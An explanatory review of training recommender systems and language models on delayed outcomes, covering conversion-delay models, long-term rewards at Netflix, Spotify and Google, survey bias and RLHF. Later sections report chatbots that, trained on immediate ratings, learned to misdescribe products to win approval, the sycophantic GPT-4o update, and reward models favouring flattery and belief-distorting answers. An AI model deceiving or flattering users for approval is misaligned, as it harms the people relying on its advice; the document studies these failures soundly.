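The two models ranked clicks almost equally well, but the direct model predicted 24% more lasting sales than occurred, while the combined model predicted 4% more. A bidder that pays in proportion to the predicted probability would overpay by the same percentage. The direct model treats a refunded purchase and a click without a purchase as the same kind of failure, although people who buy and then get a refund behave very differently from people who never buy.

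The paper's method, TESLA, corrects each stage for delay with weights like Yang and colleagues'. It closed 81% of the gap in ranking accuracy between a frozen model and an oracle. DEFER closed 69%, the most of the eight earlier methods that the researchers had adapted to refunds. The strongest competitor in Kuaishou's comparison ranked only sixth for ordinary purchases on this dataset, so a method's rank on one company's data is weak evidence of how it will perform on another's.

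The main tests counted only refunds within three days of the purchase, although the paper notes that refunds can come weeks later. TESLA still outperformed Yang and colleagues' method when the limit was five or seven days. The dataset contains 3.7 million purchases and 2 million refunds, which overstates Taobao's overall refund rate because the researchers deliberately included more users with high refund rates.

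When customers buy repeatedly, the first sale provides an incomplete label. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, add up everything a customer buys in the seven days after a click. Purchases immediately after the click made up about 40% of the seven-day total, and the share rose to a little over 60% after one day. A system that bids based on expected sales value but trains only on the first purchase would therefore undervalue ads that bring in repeat customers.

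The READER method first estimates whether a customer will buy more than once, and it uses separate predictors for one-time and repeat buyers because repeat buyers spend much more and their totals vary more. When a purchase arrives, the system estimates how much more the customer will spend, based on the time since the click and the number of purchases so far, and trains on the estimated total. After seven days it trains on the real total. It must also undo the error from the customer's last purchase, when it added an estimate of further spending although none followed.

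Estimating the missing value reduced prediction error by 9% compared with using the same two predictors on the incomplete totals. But READER's predictions were within 20% of the real value for only 26% of clicks. For a version trained on the final totals in advance, the figure was 41%, so a large part of a customer's spending is unpredictable even without any delay.

### A timely label can still be the wrong one

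All these methods estimate what a record will contain once it is complete, but they don't test whether that record is a good measure of what the advertiser wants. If the table maker trained its bidder on lead forms, a delay model would have almost nothing to correct, because most forms arrive within minutes of the click. The bidder would estimate leads accurately and still move the money to keyword A.

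Missing sales cause a less obvious error. Suppose the website can't recognize visitors after seven days, so the platform never matches a later sale to its click. The delay model's training data then contains no sales after day seven, and the model predicts that all buyers buy within a week. It counts slower buyers as people who never buy, yet its predictions match the platform's records perfectly because the records omit the same sales. A fixed deadline has a similar effect, because a customer who buys after it counts as a failure however long the system waits. A delay model also can't separate the sales an ad caused from those that would have happened without it.

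In Gu and colleagues' main online test, DEFER raised the conversion rate by 8.5% in two parts of Alibaba's advertising system. In both parts, a "conversion" meant adding an item to the shopping cart rather than buying it. DEFER was compared with a model that had stopped training, so some of the gain may have come simply from using newer data.

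## How do recommender systems train for long-term satisfaction?

An advertiser can often match a sale to the click that led to it, but a streaming service can't tell which recommendations helped persuade a member to renew, because the member may have seen thousands of them by then.

*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) compares measuring one recommendation's long-term effect to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifelong health. In the earlier retention example, a test needed 1.4 million members in each group to detect a rise from 90% to 90.1%. If each member saw 1,000 recommendations that month and all of them contributed equally, a single recommendation had a thousandth of that effect. By the same formula, detecting it would take a million times as many members, or 1.4 trillion per group.

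People also change their habits rarely and slowly. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studied 2 million occasional visitors to a platform with billions of users. After five months, only 2.3% had become frequent visitors. In a ten-month record, the median change took 14 weeks. Some people switched in less than a month, while others went back and forth for much longer.

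Even when a person's listening clearly increases, *credit assignment* (working out which earlier action caused a later result) is hard. Suppose someone finds a podcast through a search, sees a reminder on the home page a week later and becomes a regular listener. The search result may have been worth little without the reminder. At Spotify, separate teams run the search page, the home page and the playlists, and each optimizes for its own immediate results.

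Companies therefore train on results that arrive sooner or are more closely connected to a single recommendation. They then run experiments to check whether longer-term results improve too.

### Netflix's engineered reward

In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) call retention their "north star" but consider it impractical as the only training signal. They treat recommendation as a *contextual bandit*, a bandit problem in which the system knows something about the member and the visit before it chooses. For each recommendation, they calculate a proxy reward from the member's response, such as playing the title, finishing it or giving it a thumbs-up. The simplest reward is 1 for a play and 0 otherwise, but a system optimized too heavily for it promotes clickbait.

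Finishing a series is a better sign of satisfaction than starting one, but it can take weeks. If Netflix waited for that information, its recommender would be out of date and do especially badly with new titles. Netflix instead predicts the missing feedback and trains on the prediction.

Suppose the reward is 1 point for playing a series and 4 more for finishing it. A member watches two of the eight episodes on the first day, and 60% of past members who did that eventually finished. The training program can immediately use a reward of 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4. If the member has watched six episodes after a week, the chance of finishing might be 90% and the reward 4.6. If the member has watched nothing more after three weeks, the chance might be 10% and the reward 1.4.

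In this example, the predicted rewards are right on average as long as the predicted chances are, because the reward adds the points for finishing to the points for playing. If Netflix gave a bonus only for titles that a member both finished and liked, it would need to predict the chance that the member does both.

The approach uses one model to predict the missing feedback during training and another to choose recommendations. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions contain no information beyond the feedback already observed. But they let engineers write a simple rule about whether members finish a show and give it a thumbs-up, instead of a complicated one about early viewing patterns. The predictions can also fill in ratings for members who finish a show without rating it.

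Engineers still have to guess which reward best represents satisfaction. They propose one, train a recommender on it and run an A/B test. Pan and colleagues often find that an improved model earns more of the proxy reward on past data but leaves the metrics in the A/B test unchanged or makes them worse. They usually attribute this to a flaw in the reward, and one of their remedies is to adjust the reward until the model that earns more of it also does better in the A/B test. This can work, but A/B tests are noisy, so the more rewards engineers try, the more likely they are to keep one that won by chance.

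Pan and colleagues explain how Netflix predicts delayed feedback and say the method has proved effective, but they give no figures for how much it improves retention or any other long-term outcome.

### Spotify's model of listening habits

Maystre and colleagues at Spotify made the problem easier by estimating how a podcast recommendation affects a person's later listening to the same podcast, rather than everything the person later does in the app. They assume that recommendations improve long-term satisfaction largely by helping people form habits of listening to particular podcasts. In an illustrative experiment on past data, their approach needed up to 120,000 times less data than a more general one.

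They derive the method from *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to choose actions that raise its total reward over time. The value of recommending a podcast is

value = (chance of a listen with the recommendation − chance without it) × (listening days if the person listens today − listening days if not)

The listening days include today and the period that follows. The subtractions limit the credit to the recommendation's incremental effect. For podcasts that a person has never heard, the subtracted terms are close to zero. Spotify checked this by selecting promotions for some users without showing them. Those users were about a tenth as likely to discover the selected podcast as users who saw the promotion. For new podcasts, the value is therefore roughly

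score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected number of return days)

Spotify counts return days over about two months. Suppose the system has to choose between two shows:

| | Chance of a first listen | Expected return days | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity interviews | 10% | 2 | 0.30 |
| Weekly history show | 6% | 9 | 0.60 |

A recommender that trains on first listens would choose the interviews, but this one chooses the history show.

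The existing system predicted first listens. To predict return days, Spotify trained a second model on people who had discovered each podcast at least 60 days earlier, anywhere in the app. Using discoveries from the whole app gives the model far more data than a single part of the home page could. But this approach assumes that people with the same tastes return equally often whether they found a podcast through a search or a banner.

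Maystre and colleagues tested the method on a banner that recommended one podcast to each user. The control group saw the podcast they were most likely to try. For 37% of users, all the versions in the test chose the same podcast, so the comparison covers the other 63%. Over 60 days, users who got the method's recommendations spent 81% more minutes with the recommended podcast than the control group and listened to it on 32% more days. Median listening time also rose by more than 80%, so a few heavy listeners don't explain the result. First listens fell, as expected from a system that no longer optimized for them. The predicted number of return days matched the actual number almost perfectly, which supports the assumption about searches and banners.

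These gains are in the long-term outcome the system was trained to improve, measured over the full 60 days. But more listening to one podcast could mean less listening to others. A nine-week test of a whole row of recommendations measured podcast listening across the app. In the eighth week, total podcast listening was 1.7% higher than in the control group. The test also found a 5.4% rise in the number of users who found a podcast they kept listening to, defined as listening on at least three separate days and for two hours in total during the first six weeks. The benefits of early recommendations took many weeks to appear in full, so a short test could have greatly underestimated them.

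The 1.7% increase makes it unlikely that the new podcasts merely replaced old ones. People may still have listened to less music, and the increase doesn't show that more of them kept their subscriptions.

The subtractions matter more for a podcast that someone already follows, because a loyal listener will probably play the next episode without a reminder. In data on three podcasts, reminders often appeared to have the most effect on people who had listened less recently. Maystre and colleagues had not tested this idea in a live experiment.

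### Judging new podcasts before 60 days have passed

Spotify's second model learns only from discoveries that are at least 60 days old, so it gives every new podcast the same default value, whether the podcast is promising or poor. *Impatient Bandits* describes how Spotify addressed this by learning from each day of listening as it arrives.

The method uses a *Bayesian filter*, which starts with a range of plausible values for each podcast and narrows it as data come in. The starting range comes from records of earlier podcasts, which show how much podcasts differ in total listening and how closely listening on one day predicts listening on another.

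For example, suppose that people who discovered earlier podcasts listened on an average of 10 of the next 60 days. The averages for individual podcasts had a standard deviation of 4 days. In the first week alone, the average was 2 days, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between podcasts, and the first-week and 60-day averages had a correlation of 0.8. The first listeners to a new podcast average 2.5 days in the first week. If there are enough of them to make that average precise, the estimate for 60 days is

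10 + 0.8 × (4/0.5) × (2.5 − 2) = 13.2 days

The remaining uncertainty is a standard deviation of 4 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 2.4 days.

With only a few listeners, the filter relies more on the starting range. If individuals' first-week totals have a standard deviation of 1.5 days, the average of nine listeners has a standard error of 0.5. That is as large as the expected difference between podcasts, so the filter moves its estimate only half as far, to 11.6 days, with a standard deviation of 3.3. More listeners bring the estimate closer to 13.2, but even a million couldn't reduce the standard deviation below 2.4 days, because the first week doesn't fully determine the other seven and a half weeks.

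The *Value of Progressive Feedback* measures how much these partial records help. Formally, it is the mutual information between a podcast's true average reward and all the records available so far, given the complete records. The calculation assumes that every earlier user received that podcast, so the result describes the data and not a particular algorithm. If everything follows a normal distribution, the formula is

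value of progressive feedback = log(standard deviation with complete records only / standard deviation with partial records as well)

In the example, no complete records exist yet, and with many first-week listeners the value is log(4/2.4) ≈ 0.51. *Impatient Bandits* proves an upper limit on the average regret for the users served on any given day. Apart from a small rounding term, partial records multiply that limit by e^(−value), which is e^(−0.51) ≈ 0.6 here. If early listening did not help predict later listening, the factor would be 1 and the algorithm would do no better than one that waited for complete records.

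The algorithm chooses podcasts by *Thompson sampling*. For each user, it draws a random value from every podcast's current range and recommends the podcast with the highest draw. A podcast with a modest but uncertain estimate is sometimes recommended, which gives the algorithm more data about it.

The researchers simulated this with real listening records from 200 podcasts. The method had only slightly more regret than an oracle that saw all 60 days immediately, and much less than a variant that waited for complete records. Another variant learned only from whether people came back on the second day, and it kept choosing the wrong podcasts even after a long time. The two published versions of *Impatient Bandits* report different early results for this second-day variant. In the 2023 version, it performed about as well as the method for about a month. In the later version, it did about as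 badly during the first 60 days as the variant that waited for complete records.

The advantage persisted in a simulation that replaced one of 60 available podcasts every day. After 340 days, the filter had less than half the regret of either alternative. The version that waited never caught up, because by the time it had data on a podcast, the podcast was about to be replaced.

The filter depends heavily on its starting range. With an uninformative range in place of the one from earlier podcasts, the method did about as badly as waiting. A company with no record of similar items therefore can't expect the same benefit. Even a company with good records could get misleading estimates if people listen to a new format differently.

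Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users. The control group had the system from the previous tests, which learned only from complete 60-day records. Both groups saw about the same number of recommendations for recently released podcasts. In the group with the filter, there were nearly 30% more first listens per recommendation and over 50% more listening in the next 60 days, whether measured in minutes or days. The system with the filter showed fewer podcasts that people later abandoned and more that they kept listening to.

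Across all podcasts in that part of the app, 60-day minutes per recommendation rose by more than 10%, alongside the 7% increase in active days and slight fall in discoveries described above. Spotify measured these effects from actual 60-day listening, not the filter's forecasts. However, the live system always ranked podcasts by their best estimates and didn't deliberately try uncertain ones. The test therefore supports the filter, but the evidence for combining it with Thompson sampling comes from simulations.

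A service without a long history can start with short-term results and move to longer-term ones. *Progressive Horizon Learning* (Yi, Zumwalt and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system from Amazon. One model predicts an outcome, such as retention, after 1, 7, 14, 30 and 60 days. Like Gu and colleagues' model of delayed sales, it trains each prediction only on records old enough for the outcome to be known. The recommender uses the longest period with enough such records (for example, 10,000) and accurate enough predictions.

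Yi and colleagues report that this outperformed competing methods in simulations and in experiments with real data. At launch, though, such a system still optimizes for short-term results. It makes some choices at random. Without them, the first long-term records would mainly cover items that did well in the short term.

### Google's search for early signs of frequent visits

Spotify knew which later behaviour it wanted from a podcast recommendation. Wang and colleagues at Google had a broader goal, more frequent visits to the platform, and looked for earlier behaviours that predicted it. They compared occasional visitors who became frequent ones with those who didn't. They examined behaviours such as the variety of topics people viewed, how often they returned to the same items, how much of each item they finished and how soon they came back to particular pages.

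Wang and colleagues trained a model on users' first four weeks of behaviour to predict who would be a frequent visitor at the end of the 20 weeks. Given one user who became a frequent visitor and one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher score about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they compared only people who had viewed similar numbers of items at the start, accuracy fell to between 57% and 63%. Some of the original accuracy therefore probably came from differences in how active people already were.

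Variety of topics and time between home page visits were consistently among the best predictors. Wang and colleagues argue that a behaviour that predicts well in many groups of users is more likely to be a cause. But free time could be a confounder in every group, as in the autoplay example, so only an experiment can show whether encouraging variety leads to more visits.

For the first experiment, they measured variety by *entropy*:

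entropy = −sum over topics of (share of viewing × log of that share)

Entropy is higher when people view more topics and divide their viewing more evenly among them. Google multiplied the existing reward for each item that a user viewed by

e^(5 × change in entropy)

Suppose a user has viewed ten items in the past two weeks, five about cooking and five about football. Viewing an eleventh item, this one about history, raises the entropy from 0.69 to 0.93 and multiplies the reward by about 3.3. Viewing another football item instead slightly lowers the entropy and multiplies the reward by 0.98. An item the user ignores gets no reward, so the system can't increase its reward just by showing unfamiliar topics.

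The result depends on how the company defines variety. As occasional visitors became frequent ones, they viewed more topics and the entropy of their viewing rose. But the number of topics per item viewed fell, and their viewing became less evenly spread across the topics they had tried. An engineer who chose either of the last two measures and followed the same correlation would have rewarded less variety.

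In the live test, the entropy reward improved a general measure of enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visits, and both gains grew during the experiment. These results are encouraging, but the second measure only approximates the long-term outcome.

The other experiment rewarded quick returns to the home page. A recommended item earned 11 times its usual reward if a user viewed it, came back to the home page within a set time, and watched something substantial. Overall visits increased, mainly among people who had rarely visited before. Users also viewed more items that satisfied them.

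Here Google measured visits directly, but only during the test. The reward favoured items that people viewed shortly before returning, so one would expect successful training to increase visits somewhat. Wang and colleagues don't report whether a larger number of occasional visitors had become frequent ones five months later, the result they used to choose the rewards.

### Asking users directly

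Clicks and viewing time record what people do, which can be very different from what they say they want (Christakopoulou, 2025). A person may watch a video to the end and still consider it a waste of time. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Xu, Badam and colleagues (2021) note that surveys about items people have viewed can provide information that engagement data lack. But a company can ask about only a tiny share of all viewing, and many people don't answer.

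A second model can predict the missing survey answers. Suppose a video service records 10 million views a day and gets survey answers for 20,000 of them. The model learns how those answers relate to information available for every view, such as the topic, the viewing time and the person's history. It then predicts an answer for each of the remaining 9.98 million views, so the recommender can train on all 10 million.

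The company can combine these predictions with its existing reward, a technique called *reward shaping*. For example, a long video might earn 10 points for viewing time and have a 30% chance of a satisfied answer, while a shorter one might earn 6 points and have an 80% chance of a satisfied answer. Multiplying the points by the chance gives 3 for the long video and 4.8 for the short one, so the recommender learns to prefer the short one.

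The model can be wrong if satisfied and dissatisfied people answer at different rates. Suppose 10,000 people watch each of two videos:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied viewers | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of satisfied viewers who answer | 2% | 3% |
| Share of dissatisfied viewers who answer | 2% | 1% |
| Satisfied answers | 120 | 150 |
| Dissatisfied answers | 80 | 50 |
| Apparent satisfaction | 60% | 75% |

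More people liked video A, but B scored higher in the survey. Both videos received 200 answers, so the overall response rate doesn't reveal the problem. A model trained on these answers would also make the same error on similar videos that nobody had rated.

If heavy users answer a survey more often than light users, the company can correct for this by giving each light user's answer more weight. Weighting fails if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, satisfaction itself affects who answers. In that case, the company could try harder to reach a random sample of people who didn't respond, and compare their answers with those of the people who responded at first.

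Predicted satisfaction is also subject to Goodhart's law, so the company needs to survey users again about the items the current recommender chooses, preferably using a random sample of views.

A survey shown immediately after a video also comes too early to capture later regret. Surveying users a month later would help, but an in-app survey would miss everyone who had stopped using the app by then. If many of them left because they were dissatisfied, the average score could rise as the service got worse.

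## What happens when language models are trained on immediate approval?

Someone who rates a video has at least watched it, but someone who rates a chatbot's advice usually hasn't followed it yet. Chatbots still learn partly from such ratings, through RLHF. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model* then learns to give each answer a score r that reproduces these choices:

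P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the reward model predicts that raters will prefer A 73% of the time. The language model then writes answers to many prompts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A common variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' comparisons.

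### The forecast inside a rating

A rater can see immediately whether a poem rhymes. When a customer asks a shop's chatbot which television to buy, the value of the answer depends on a television that the customer hasn't seen. Because the chatbot's answer can influence the customer's forecast, Liang and colleagues distinguish two quantities:

- foresight value = expected benefit, given what the person believes after the conversation
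- hindsight value = expected benefit, given an estimate of the real situation that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by helping the customer find a better television or by making a bad one sound good. Only a better television raises the hindsight value. Hiring more raters doesn't solve this, because they would all read the same misleading description.

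*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications. But a model that learns from approval can learn to write convincing justifications for bad advice.

Researchers can also ask raters explicitly about the future. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), participants ranked six answers by what the advice seeker would most want at that moment, and by what would help most in the longer run. This separates comfort from usefulness, but the longer-run ranking is still a prediction.

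### An experiment in a simulated shop

Liang and colleagues tested whether showing raters the outcome first would help. They built three settings where a chatbot advises customers on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each setting has ten categories, such as televisions and laptops. The customer chooses among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot sees all the features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes also wants the lowest price.

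The *true utility* of the conversation depends on what the customer does:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying an option that lacks the required feature
- lowest price of any suitable option / price paid, for buying a suitable option

If the two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860, for example, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and provided the training ratings. It talked to two shops' chatbots, decided what to buy and judged which shop had served it better. With immediate feedback, it made this judgment before seeing how the purchases turned out. With *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), it first saw a simulated outcome. In the main version, called partial hindsight, this outcome covered only the chosen product.

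Training on immediate feedback raised the shopping chatbot's satisfaction rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. An average that low means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed. With partial hindsight, utility rose to 0.18. The restaurant and course settings showed the same pattern. DPO with immediate feedback lowered utility less, to −0.51. Standard reinforcement learning keeps generating new answers and testing them against the reward model, so it may have had more chances to exploit the model's errors.

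Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people, each of whom used one. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
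|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The difference of 0.05 between the first ratings could easily be due to chance. If it were real, an A/B test would need about 6,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the test did detect it, a company that trusted the result would launch the worse chatbot.

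First ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with true utility. First ratings of the chatbot trained on hindsight did, probably because its descriptions were accurate enough for customers to judge their purchases. Training on hindsight therefore also made the fast signal more informative.

The study took each person about five minutes. Participants followed a requirement the researchers gave them, chose from fixed questions and didn't spend their own money. Their "hindsight" came from reading a fact on a screen. The study showed that people lower their ratings when they learn that a chatbot misled them, but it didn't test how they would feel after months with a product.

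The simulated raters also need checking. In a separate test with ten scenarios, the large model agreed every time with the majority of 30 people about which shop was better. This is encouraging, but ten out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 75%, and a majority vote doesn't show how much individuals disagreed.

### Why a rough simulation can be enough

Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot admits this, the customer leaves and the utility is 0. If it falsely claims that one of them does, the customer buys it and the utility is −1. Immediately afterwards, the misled customer is happier than a customer who was told the truth.

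Now suppose a simulator guesses whether the chosen television has 8K resolution and is wrong 20% of the time. The average simulated utility of the false answer is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

This is still below 0, so training favours the honest answer. The errors weaken the signal but don't reverse it, as long as the simulator is right more than half the time.

The result changes if the simulator reads the conversation and believes the false claim in half of all cases:

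0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.2

The false answer now scores higher than the honest one, as it does in this example whenever the simulator believes more than 37.5% of false claims. To prevent this, Liang and colleagues leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. They also tried replacing the large simulator with the much smaller model they were training. Utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

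Keeping the simulator independent is easier in a shop than in most conversations about personal problems. The shop has a product list, but someone who asks whether to quit a job may be the only source of information about it. If the chatbot has wrongly convinced this person that their boss is hostile, a simulator that relies on the person's account will repeat the mistake.

Independence also doesn't prevent the language model from exploiting the simulator's consistent errors. If a simulator always overestimates how well confrontations with a boss turn out, training will favour advice to confront the boss, even if the simulator never sees the chatbot's words. This is the selection effect behind Goodhart's law, with the simulator as the proxy.

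A simulation can also be too narrow. In one failure case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it and learned that it met the requirement, but not that a suitable model cost $180 less. People who follow real advice also rarely find out what would have happened otherwise.

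The simulation must also look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues give a limit on the error from stopping after N steps. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the error in comparing two answers is at most

γ^(N+1) × largest possible difference in total benefit

Suppose each month counts 90% as much as the one before. After 12 months, the limit is still 0.9^13, or about 25% of the largest possible difference. A buyer can tell on the first day whether a television has 8K resolution, but the effects of quitting a job can last for years.

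### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o update to ChatGPT in April 2025, when the product had 500 million weekly users. Its reinforcement learning already combined scores for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

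A change in weights can have this effect even if the new signal is often useful. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.70 on the primary signal and 0.60 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.62 and 0.85. The honest answer has the higher combined score (0.69 to 0.64) when thumbs ratings get 10% of the weight, but the flattering one does (0.69 to 0.67) when they get 30%. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

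The company's offline tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, yet the instructions for hands-on testing didn't mention it explicitly. Some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. It watched early usage over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily.

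In a longer report on 2 May, OpenAI listed more specific changes. It would test for sycophancy before each launch, give more weight to expert testers and offer some users an early "alpha" version. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good. These checks could catch a similar update earlier, but none measures what happens to users later. OpenAI didn't explain in the report how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

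The case doesn't isolate the forecasting problem, because people may enjoy flattery without expecting any later benefit from it.

Thumbs ratings have other faults. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of chat models in a live product, reports that users often gave no rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, then gave a thumbs-up after the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore scored long answers higher than useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common, so the model learned to score flattery highly. Both are errors of credit assignment. The developers stopped using the predictions as a direct target for reinforcement learning and now use them only as additional scores for ranking sampled answers.

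Developers can choose a better feedback button by checking which ratings predict later behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) examined whether new users of Meta AI were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose first-day share of thumbs-up ratings was 10 percentage points higher had 5% higher odds of staying active. If half of users would otherwise stay, that means about 51.2% would. "Love" reactions correlated more strongly with staying active, so the developers trained on those instead. But these are correlations across users, and enthusiastic people may both react warmly and return more often. A flattering chatbot could also increase both "Love" reactions and return visits without helping anyone.

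### Ratings after people act

The most direct evidence would come from people who rate the same answer before and after acting on it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people spent two weeks using a browser extension meant to collect such ratings. The extension prompted them for a first rating after a conversation about a practical subject, such as shopping, travel or homework. When they later opened a related email, it prompted them to report whether their rating had changed.

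The participants rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Their trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Other ratings rose. One participant read several papers after discussing a school project, then raised the ratings for accuracy and relevance.

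This is weak evidence of a general decline. The fall in trust was significant (p = 0.045), but the other four types of rating showed no significant change. With five independent tests and no real changes, there is a 23% chance of at least one significant result. Most of the conversations were about homework. Also, a related email doesn't prove that someone acted on the advice. The surveys may have affected the ratings too, since one participant reported that the repeated questions encouraged them to be more critical.

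*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, used ordinary ratings of Anthropic's chatbot. It looked for conversations with *disempowerment potential*, meaning they might lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't their own or to actions that conflicted with their values. The most common severe risk was distorting the user's beliefs, which was found in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations sampled from one week in December 2025. Moderate or severe risks of any type were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

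Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether that potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Training directly on those ratings could therefore encourage the behaviour, but a reward model that combines several aims may be less biased. Sharma and colleagues tested such a model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each and used the reward model to choose among them. Stronger selection did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers, although the automatic grader was noisy and could have missed a small effect.

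Conversations with signs that harm had already happened, through distorted actions or value judgements, received a much lower share of thumbs-up than average. Some users, for example, had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the chatbot, then returned with comments such as "it wasn't me." The lower ratings fit the idea that approval falls once people see the consequences, but the study compared different conversations, not the same person's ratings at two times. Low ratings were also partly to be expected, because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify these cases. The study missed people who regretted a message but never returned to the conversation.

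Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, were an exception and still gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Anthropic describes some who thanked the chatbot for opening their eyes while sending confrontational messages or ending relationships. Asking these users for another rating a month later would help only if they had discovered the mistake by then.

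## Can language models be trained on outcomes that arrive later?

Even ratings given later can mislead a chatbot's developers, whereas a verifiable reward, such as the result of a unit test, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers have adapted training methods designed for these rewards to outcomes that take days or months to arrive.

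### Learning from a group of attempts

One widely used method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58.

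If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, reports that the number of questions the model always gets right grows during training, so fewer questions in each batch contribute to learning. The system therefore discards questions whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and samples more until the batch is full.

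This gets expensive when successes are rare. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a model with a 10% success rate needs about 10 attempts on average to produce both a success and a failure. The same calculation for other success rates gives:

| Success rate | Chance that a group of eight teaches nothing | Average attempts until there is a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
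| 50% | 0.8% | 3 |
| 10% | 43% | 10 |
| 1% | 92% | 100 |

Even a group with both correct and incorrect answers may produce only a small update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of the update depends on the spread of the rewards, which is largest when half the answers are correct.

A model can make a hundred attempts at a maths problem, but it may not be practical to have it run a business for three months a hundred times. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) points out that when every attempt in a group fails, subtracting the group mean removes the information in those failures. If correct answers instead count as +1 and wrong ones as −1, with no mean subtracted, eight failures still push the model away from all eight answers, though they give it no example of a correct one.

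### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

A reward based only on the final answer is the same for a sound solution as for a lucky guess. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, had a language model check the reasoning behind correct answers to maths problems, and it found errors in 20–40% of these answers. When they trained a model on such problems, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

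Flawed solutions can help a weak model at first, because it seldom produces a fully sound one. Later they reinforce bad habits. Ding and colleagues give a sound solution a reward of 1, a wrong answer −1, and a correct answer with flawed reasoning 0. Subtracting the group mean then changes the effect of the 0 as the model improves:

| | Sound | Correct but flawed | Wrong | Group mean | Flawed answer compared with the mean |
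|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 1 | 2 | 5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Later in training | 5 | 2 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Training first makes the flawed solutions more likely and later makes them less likely. In tests, this method reduced flawed reasoning and raised accuracy, but it depends on a second model to find the errors, and that model can make mistakes.

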